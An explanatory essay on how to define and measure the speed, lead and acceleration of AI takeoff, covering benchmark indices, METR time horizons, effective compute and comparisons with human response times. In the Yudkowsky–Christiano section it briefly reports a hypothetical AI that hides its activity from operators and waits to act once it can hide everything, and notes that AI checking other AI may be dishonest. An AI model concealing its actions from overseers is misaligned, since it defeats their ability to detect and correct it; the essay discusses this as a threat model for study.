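# Defining and Measuring the Speed, Lead and Acceleration of AI Progress in Takeoff Models

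## What a claim about AI takeoff says

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with modest influence on the world to AI that far exceeds human ability. Researchers disagree about how long it will last, how abrupt it will be, and whether one company or country will end up far ahead of the others. In most of their scenarios, AI systems become good enough at research to help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If that loop is strong enough, years of progress could happen in months, which is usually called an intelligence explosion.

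Part of the disagreement comes from how people word their forecasts. For example, nobody could check the claim "takeoff will be fast and the leader will win", because the speaker has left five things unspecified.

A claim about AI takeoff specifies, among other things, which quantity to measure. This could be AI ability or the size of the economy, and one could jump while the other barely changes. Even a single kind of progress can look steady or sudden depending on the scale. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper about a benchmark in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 completely changes society, even though IQ triples in both years.

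The claim also lacks a standard of comparison. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is very fast compared with the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years, but it is the normal rate for AI over that period.

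The word "fast" is also ambiguous. Some people take it to mean a steep rise and others an early date, but a transition could begin in 2060 and be over in a week.

The fourth gap is that the speaker has not said whether progress will keep accelerating, or what would count as acceleration. Growth by the same percentage every year is often called accelerating because each year's gain is larger than the last, but it can also be called steady because the growth rate is constant.

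Fifth, the claim does not specify whom the leader is ahead of. In a 2008 blog post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson considered firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He noted that with more competitors, the best firm beats the runner-up by less but beats the average by more. Ten new AI companies could therefore shrink the leader's lead over second place and widen its lead over the average company.

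### Levels, speeds and growth rates

The level is the value of an index of AI ability at a given time, such as 100. Speed is the change in the level per unit of time, such as 100 points a year. The growth rate is the speed divided by the current level, so a gain of 100 points in a year is 100% growth from a level of 100 but 33% growth from a level of 300. The doubling time is how long the level takes to double at its current growth rate. If A is the level, the speed is dA/dt, the growth rate is g = (1/A) dA/dt, and the doubling time is ln 2 / g. For growth in yearly steps, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + the yearly rate).

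The table follows three indices from the same starting point. The brackets hold the gain over the past year and the growth rate.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 (+100, 100%) | 200 (+100, 100%) | 200 (+100, 100%) |
| 2 | 300 (+100, 50%) | 400 (+200, 100%) | 600 (+400, 200%) |
| 3 | 400 (+100, 33%) | 800 (+400, 100%) | 2,400 (+1,800, 300%) |

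Linear growth has a constant speed, so its growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, and here the index doubles every year. In super-exponential growth the growth rate rises, and the doubling time in the last column shrinks from 12 months to about 7.6 and then to 6. The three columns are identical after one year, so a forecaster with only that year's data could not tell them apart, but two years later the highest level is six times the lowest.

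Acceleration has two meanings. In physics it means a change in speed, and by that definition the exponential column accelerates, since its yearly gains go from 100 to 200 to 400. People who model takeoff more often mean a rising growth rate, and by that definition only the super-exponential column accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth-rate meaning. In one of its scenarios, AI does all AI research and neither computing power nor data limits progress. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and every later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value. If every doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take more than 40 months.

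If each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, the doubling times add up to a finite total, in this case just under 19 months, at which point the modelled level is infinite. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular, and hyperbolic growth is the usual example. The super-exponential column in the table keeps speeding up, but it is not singular because its value is finite in every year. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as a point where the model breaks down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

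To get a speed from a growth factor, we also need to know how long each round of growth takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of the neutrons emerged late, which slowed the reaction enough for its intensity to double every two minutes. With the same factor and no reliance on late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, "each AI system designs a successor 10% better than itself" does not give a speed without the time it takes to design each successor.

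### From Good to AI 2027

The statistician Irving John Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. The usual citation is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The paragraph making this argument gives no duration for the explosion and no unit for measuring it.

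Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the pace of AI takeoff in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its inventions to itself, uses them to improve its own toolmaking, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He doubted this plan could work. Douglas Engelbart's team had tried something similar in the 1960s, building computer tools to help build better tools, and had shown the public its first computer mouse in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and that factors like this explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had failed.

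According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, so his view should not be classed as "slow". The two disagreed mainly about locality, meaning whether one project could outrun everybody else or the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky later sorted the positions by the return on reinvested intelligence. If the return is below one, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, economic growth rises gradually. Yudkowsky called this combustion and attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If the return is far above one and reinvestment is quick, the result is an explosion.

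In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes or days, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of improving it, so improvement speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty.

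In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano moved the argument to economic growth. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build slightly worse AI before anybody built the extremely capable kind, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Yudkowsky disputed this in a later debate. He argued that regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy until it no longer mattered, and that some inventions, such as the atomic bomb, do little until they cross a threshold. He also pointed to the jump from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains brought a huge gain in power. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas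 AI developers work directly on usefulness. This answer weakens the analogy with evolution but does not address the argument about regulation. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model made the quantities explicit by tying AI ability to computing power. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, its central prediction is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described a similar progression as a sequence of events, from the AI of the day through the automation of AI research to rapid gains in ability. Sarma and colleagues note that even this aggressive timetable may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, since reaching human-level AI soon does not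 imply a sudden jump afterwards.

By late 2026 these definitions had practical consequences. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures how fast AI itself is improving, yet Anthropic's safety policy now contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider limits on how far AI capabilities may rise within a given period. Enforcing such a limit requires choosing a measure and a baseline, and they concede that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion is still future work.

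### "Slow" and "fast"

Because of this history, "slow takeoff" has several incompatible meanings. Besides the ones above, Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity grows. Others use "takeoff" only for very high economic growth, perhaps above 30% a year. Under that definition, superintelligent computers could exist even if no takeoff had ever happened.

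Two imaginary futures show how much the definitions differ. In future A, several rival companies improve their AI side by side. World output doubles over four years, then doubles again in one year. During that last year, the companies' systems go from human level to superintelligence in eight months. In future B, a single secretive laboratory takes five years to go from human level to superintelligence, while regulation keeps its systems out of ordinary business. World output keeps growing at its present pace, which doubles it about every 25 years. Then the laboratory releases its systems and output doubles within a year.

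| What to track | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Time from human level to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Moderate: 8 months | Moderate: 5 years |
| Doublings of world output (Christiano) | Slow | Fast |
| AI's share of economic activity (Baumann) | Rises over several years | Rises within a year |
| Whether one project outruns the rest (Hanson and Yudkowsky) | No | Yes |

Future B's takeoff lasts more than seven times as long by Bostrom's measure, but it is still the fast one by Christiano's test. The two measures give different results because AI abilities and their effects can change at different speeds, as Sarma and colleagues also point out: abilities may improve rapidly inside laboratories before anybody deploys the systems. Capability takeoff is how fast AI abilities improve, and impact takeoff is how fast their effects on the world grow. Future B has a five-year capability takeoff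 and a very abrupt impact takeoff.

Whether progress is "continuous" or "discontinuous" depends on which measure is used and how its past trend is extended. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure well above its past trend, and gives its size as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In future B, world output makes such a jump, with about 25 years of growth arriving in one, but the laboratory's own ability index may show none. AI Impacts admits that extending the trend is a matter of judgment. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so an observer in 1800 who projected the previous hundred years forward would have guessed far too low.

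A continuous takeoff can still be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Davidson considers "slow" a misnomer for this kind of progress.

Newcomers to the debate are most likely to confuse a takeoff's speed with its date. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon admits to having long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time. Christiano uses the term for a smooth takeoff, which Raemon weakly expects to be quicker on average because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. That expectation doesn't follow from the definitions alone. A commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* observes that one person can coherently expect an explosion next week while another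 expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200.

Raemon would replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Either pair better describes the shape of the curve, but neither gives its length. A unit of time is better for that, as in "a takeoff of months" or "a takeoff of years", provided the speaker also names the measure and the start and end points.

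## Choosing a measure of capability and its scale

The simplest capability measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. AI systems soon answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves little room for the score to rise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores on MMLU, a test that covers subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who tracked AI progress by MMLU alone would think it had almost stopped after 2023.

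Researchers have tried to measure AI capability by combining many benchmarks, measuring tasks by how long they take humans, counting the computation behind a system, and estimating the share of human tasks it can do.

### Benchmark indices

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

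score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a system one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88%, and three units better 95%. Equal steps in capability add less and less to the score near the top, as happened with MMLU. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Two systems that never took the same test can get comparable numbers, as long as other systems took both tests.

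The benchmark scores do not determine where the scale's zero is or how big its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Its list of scores gives GPT-4 125.69 and the high-effort version of GPT-5 149.63. GPT-5 is thus 66% higher than GPT-4 on the first scale but 19% higher on the second, so percentage growth in an ECI score is meaningless.

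Comparing gaps is safer. OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both versions, so it is reasonable to call it half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. Ho and colleagues suggest using this jump as a unit but concede that it is hard to know what a system two jumps beyond today's best could do.

The index also treats ability as a single number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The index ignores speed and price. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its subject. The choice of tests matters enough that scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, which adds many private benchmarks, are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the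 organisation.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a system should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

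To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one.

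Hours of work are much easier to interpret than ECI points, but a tenfold increase in the time horizon is not always equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

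The estimates also become fragile when a system can complete nearly every task in the test. Lee reports that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record was better than the real one. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

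In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure, and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these tasks, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A long horizon on automatically marked software tasks is therefore weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere.

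### Effective compute and the share of tasks

Effective compute is the computation that developers would have needed to build a system with the methods of an earlier date. If a company uses ten times as much computation and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues relate capability C to training computation F by C = k ln F + b, where better methods raise b. They estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although estimates from their three families of Llama models range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

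This measure suits models of AI research, because researchers can work out how much computation and efficiency a given effort should produce. But it gives little information about what the resulting system can do. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even unlimited effective compute might not make current kinds of AI good at work whose quality no program can check.

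The share of tasks AI can do is closer to what employers and governments want to know. Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, weighted by economic value. Anyone using such a share must decide which tasks to list and how to weight them. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can't show further improvement once AI can do every task on the list. This makes it an awkward measure for a theory about AI that far exceeds human ability.

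Even below 100%, a change in a share can be described in several ways. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. This is a gain of 25 percentage points or a 26-fold increase, but the share that needed closer human involvement fell by only about a quarter, from 99% to 74%.

### Linear and exponential at the same time

Ord uses chess to show how much the scale matters. Suppose every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A player with strength 10 then has odds of 10 to 1 against a player with strength 1. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 points equal a tenfold difference in strength. The table shows an imaginary chess program that gains 400 Elo points every ten years, and ignores draws.

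| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of beating a 2000-rated player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 3200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same chess games, but progress is linear in Elo, exponential in strength, and almost complete when measured by the chance of winning. Ord notes that people who say chess AI is only improving linearly could just as well say it is improving exponentially.

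The apparent growth of general AI capability also depends on the scale used to measure it. According to Ho and colleagues, the capability of the best systems rose linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, and tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). By their conversion formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon grows exponentially and doubles roughly every four months. By their equation for training computation, the same gain corresponds to about a 26-fold rise in effective compute, with a range of 16-fold to 98-fold depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate the equation's constant, k.

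The name of a curve also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting trends, so a curve it calls exponential is a double exponential in hours, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Equal yearly gains, whether absolute or in percent, describe steady progress only once somebody has justified the scale. Equal absolute gains are meaningful if each step is equally hard to make or equally useful. Equal percentage gains also need a meaningful zero, which hours have and ECI points lack. Epoch AI says that moving from 100 to 110 on the ECI should in theory be as impressive as moving from 140 to 150. But that equality comes from the S-shaped curve in the method, so it doesn't show that the two steps take the same amount of research or add the same amount to what AI can accomplish.

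A scale can still be right for a particular purpose. If a takeoff model predicts how much research AI can do, the natural scale is research output, and doubling a laboratory's output has a clear meaning regardless of how ECI scores change.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose we replace a measure A with another measure B that always rises when A rises, such as the logarithm of A. B ranks systems in the same order as A, and a system that first passed some level of A in June also first passed the matching level of B in June. Time leads are therefore the same on both measures. If one company reaches a level in January and its rival reaches it in July, the lead is six months in Elo, strength or any other measure that preserves the order.

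Putting a measure on a logarithmic scale changes its ratios, growth rates and doubling times, and can change whether its growth is super-exponential. In the chess table, the program ends up 1,000 times as strong as it began but has only 1.6 times the Elo rating. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, following roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. Its growth rate keeps rising, so it is super-exponential. Its logarithm is 0.05t², whose growth rate is 2/t and falls every month. A law against super-exponential growth in AI capability would therefore have to specify the scale to be enforceable.

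All this assumes that B is the same measure in different units. A different set of tests can reverse the order of two systems, as happens with Claude on coding and image benchmarks, and this can change dates and leads too. But dates sometimes change less than levels do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a version of the time horizon that depends on where the success curves of AI and humans cross. With METR's human results, this version gives the absurd 444 billion minutes. If properly motivated programmers would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026.

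### Infinite scores

Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of measure than whether it is super-exponential does. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, because the logarithm also rises without limit when the measure does, only more slowly. If one reaches infinity on a certain date in a model, the other does so on the same date. For example, a measure that follows 1/(12 − t), with t in months, passes through 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 as t approaches 12. Its base-10 logarithm is 0, 1, 2 and 3 at those moments, and it also passes every finite level before t reaches 12.

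The rule fails when one of the measures has a ceiling. For example, an AI system's reliability can be measured by the average number of tasks it completes per mistake or by the percentage of tasks it gets right. A system that makes one mistake in 10 tasks is right 90% of the time, and one that makes one mistake in 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time. If a system never makes mistakes on those tasks, the first measure is infinite while the second is 100%. Ord calls this infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under another one.

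Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in the benchmark, of any length, with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly, lack creativity, or use far more computation than a better system would. So a forecast that the time horizon will become infinite in some year is not by itself a forecast of unlimited intelligence. He has a separate reason to doubt that AI progress will be singular, based on how long each round of improvement takes.

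### Years of progress at the earlier pace

Rescaling a capability measure doesn't change the date at which a trend reaches a given capability, so many researchers measure progress in years. They pick a baseline period and ask how long its trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. If T(a) is the date at which the baseline trend reaches level a, then going from level a₀ to level a₁ counts as T(a₁) − T(a₀) years of progress. Dividing this by the number of years the improvement actually took gives the pace as a multiple of the baseline pace.

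This works well for levels that AI has already passed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A laboratory that covered the same distance in one year would have made about 2.4 years of progress, whether the distance is 66% or 19%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the unit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when they cite METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline for that estimate as March 2024 to October 2025. Ord also uses the unit when he warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year, even if the shape of the curve never changed. Anyone using the unit has to name the baseline, because the amount of progress in a "year" depends on it. Ho and colleagues found a trend almost twice as steep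 after April 2024 as before, so a year at the older pace is less progress.

The choice of scale becomes a problem for capability levels that no system had reached by the end of the baseline. Estimating when the earlier trend would have reached them requires extending it, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Suppose the longest time horizon rose from 4 hours to 8 during a baseline year, and then from 8 hours to 32 in the year after. Progress in the second year was six times as fast if measured in hours gained, but only twice as fast if measured in doublings.

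| How the earlier trend would have continued | Time from 8 to 32 hours | Pace of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 more hours every year | 6 years | 6 times the earlier pace |
| One doubling every year | 2 years | 2 times |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 1.44 years | 1.4 times |

The measurements are identical in every row, and the two data points in the baseline year fit all three rules.

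A longer baseline narrows the options. METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did, which is strong evidence against the rule in the top row. The exponential also fitted better than the hyperbolic curve METR tried. But a later reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that the data cannot distinguish exponential from super-exponential growth in general. Four trend shapes fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts. For example, a linear trend reached a 125-year time horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while a quadratic one reached it between July 2028 and March 2032.

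How much this matters depends on how far researchers have to extrapolate the old trend. After one year at twice the earlier pace, they must extrapolate it by two years, and the plausible curves may still be close together. After one year at ten times the pace, they must extrapolate it by ten. The unit is therefore reasonably good for detecting a modest speed-up but much less reliable for measuring an intelligence explosion.

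## Comparing AI's pace with humanity's

Measuring AI progress in years of progress at an earlier pace compares AI with its own past. But many worries about takeoff concern AI's pace relative to people's: whether researchers can still check what AI systems do, whether defenders can keep up with attackers, and whether governments can pass laws in time. A forecaster who says that AI will pull far ahead of humans therefore has to specify which humans, and whether they have AI of their own.

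### One expert or all of humanity

The baseline could be a single expert, a large organisation, humanity without AI, or humanity using AI. Suppose one company's AI does as much research as 1,000 experts this year, 100,000 next year and 10 million the year after. Suppose also that the world has 10 million human researchers, and that AI tools available outside the company make them 1.1 times as productive this year, 2 times next year and 10 times the year after. The table divides the output of the company's AI by each baseline.

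| Year | One expert | An organisation of 5,000 experts | 10 million researchers without AI | The same researchers using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

In year 2 the AI does ten million times as much research as one expert, as much as humanity would without AI, and a tenth as much as everyone else does using AI. It could therefore be described as far ahead of humans or still behind them, depending on the comparison. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a similar ambiguity. An AI can count as superintelligent if it greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, but Bostrom also describes a "strong" version that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of contemporary humanity.

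AI might pass the first two baselines at almost the same time, because a company can run many copies of one system. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, if running costs are similar to today's, a single leading developer will have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands. But a million copies might not make a million times as much progress, since researchers can duplicate each other's work and some problems are hard to divide up.

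"Humanity using AI" is the only one of the four baselines that rises much as AI improves. If A is the AI's output and H is humanity's, the ratio A/H grows at the AI's growth rate minus humanity's. In the table, the output of the company's AI grows a hundredfold every year, but it gains on the researchers using AI by a factor of 55 in the first year and only 20 in the second, because the researchers' tools improve faster in the second year. This comparison needs a measure that applies to both sides and has a meaningful zero, such as research output.

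It also assumes that people control the AI on their side. If a company's staff rely on AI to check other AI and can't tell whether the checks are honest, those checks shouldn't count as a human ability. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

### If everything speeds up together

If AI speeds up everything equally, it may not matter how fast AI progresses. Suppose attackers find a new flaw in some software every 10 days, and defenders take 5 days to fix each one. On average, there is half an unfixed flaw at any time. If both sides become ten times faster, attackers find a flaw every day and defenders fix it in half a day, so the average is still half a flaw. But if only the attackers become ten times faster, they find a flaw every day and each still takes 5 days to fix, so the average rises to 5. On this view, people should worry about one side speeding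 up more than the other, rather than about speed itself.

Chan and colleagues think cybersecurity could work like the case where both sides speed up, since attack and defence are both largely digital. Their view is more plausible for finding and writing fixes than for installing them, which may require a hospital or a power station to shut down its computers at a convenient time.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* applies similar reasoning to the whole world. If slightly worse AI comes first and transforms the economy, the most powerful systems will arrive "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening". Companies, armies and safety researchers would already be using AI nearly as good as the newest system, so that system should be compared with humanity using AI. Christiano still expected the process to take only a few years and thought that policymakers could easily fail if they had not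 prepared.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) begin their written debate with Yudkowsky's line-by-line reply to that post. Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse AI will exist first, but doubts that it will have nearly as much effect. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was a step towards AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He adds that some abilities matter only when they are complete. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, because they would catch it if it acted, whereas one that can hide everything could act. The first AI might come only hours before the second, and would give people no useful experience of the danger.

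Yudkowsky also objects that people might not respond sensibly even if the world did become strange. He points to Covid, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed, and the American drug regulator kept to what he considered a leisurely pace. He thought the economy would most likely grow by 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

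The evidence since then favours Christiano in some parts of the economy. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, so imperfect AI has clearly changed AI research before anything far beyond human ability has arrived. This is much weaker evidence about industries where AI needs a regulator's permission. The Covid vaccine is a mixed example. Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised it that December. That was very quick for a vaccine, but the design took less than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky asks what good it would do to design one in an hour instead of a day.

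### Clocks that AI shortens little

How long some things take has little to do with intelligence. To find out whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, doctors have to wait five years. An American president serves a four-year term however quickly the country changes. Builders have to move materials and wait for concrete to harden. People also need time to read about a proposal, argue about it and change their minds, even if an AI can summarise the arguments in a second.

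This is a problem if AI speeds up dangers more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into each patient.

Speeding up some technologies more than others can change which arrives first. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous biological technology would arrive in 12 years and a good defence in 10.

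| Speed-up | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 10 years | Defence is 2 years early |
| Both 10 times faster | 1.2 years | 1 year | Defence is 2.4 months early |
| Danger 10 times faster, defence 4 times | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | Defence is 1.3 years late |

If AI speeds up both technologies equally, they still arrive in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from two years to 2.4 months. If hospitals need six months to install the defence, they are no longer ready in time. So calendar time matters even in a case that seems to support the argument for relative rates.

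People may be able to influence the difference. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues for speeding up AI applications that reduce risk, such as tools for forecasting and coordination. In the table, raising the defence's speed-up from 4 to 10 would gain about 18 months without slowing anything down.

Slow physical processes can protect people too. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because it would still need experiments, supply chains and permission from regulators. If a dangerous technology required a new kind of factory, nobody could produce it until the factory was built. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

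Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, asks on the blog Planned Obsolescence how fast physical technology would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She expresses the pace as the number of years of progress, at the old human rate, that those fields would make each calendar year. In the classic fast-takeoff view, AI would need only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. In the slow-takeoff view, AI would need to automate physical work too, so the change would take years. Sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. Cotra favours slowing AI down if doing so gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with the technology of 2200. Her argument is about calendar time, because people would need that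 year or two even if their defences improved as quickly as the dangers.

### Speed-up times response time

Suppose AI progress becomes 10 times faster, and a government takes two years to pass a law about AI. In that time, AI makes as much progress as it would have made in 10 × 2 = 20 years at the old pace. This is like starting to draft a law in 2006, before the first iPhone, and passing it in 2026. If AI tools halve the time needed to pass the law, the 20 years falls to 10.

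In general, if AI progress is m times its old pace, a response used to take T years, and AI makes the response s times faster, then

old-pace years of progress before the response = m × T / s.

If s equals m, only relative rates matter, and the answer is T, the same as before AI sped anything up. If s is 1, the people responding face the full speed-up of AI. Much of the disagreement between the two arguments is therefore about s, which can vary enormously between responses.

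| Response | Calendar time with AI's help | Progress at 2 times the old pace | Progress at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software flaw | 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Passing a law, with the time halved | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| Passing a law in the usual time | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| Waiting for the next presidential election, at most | 4 years | 8 years | 40 years |

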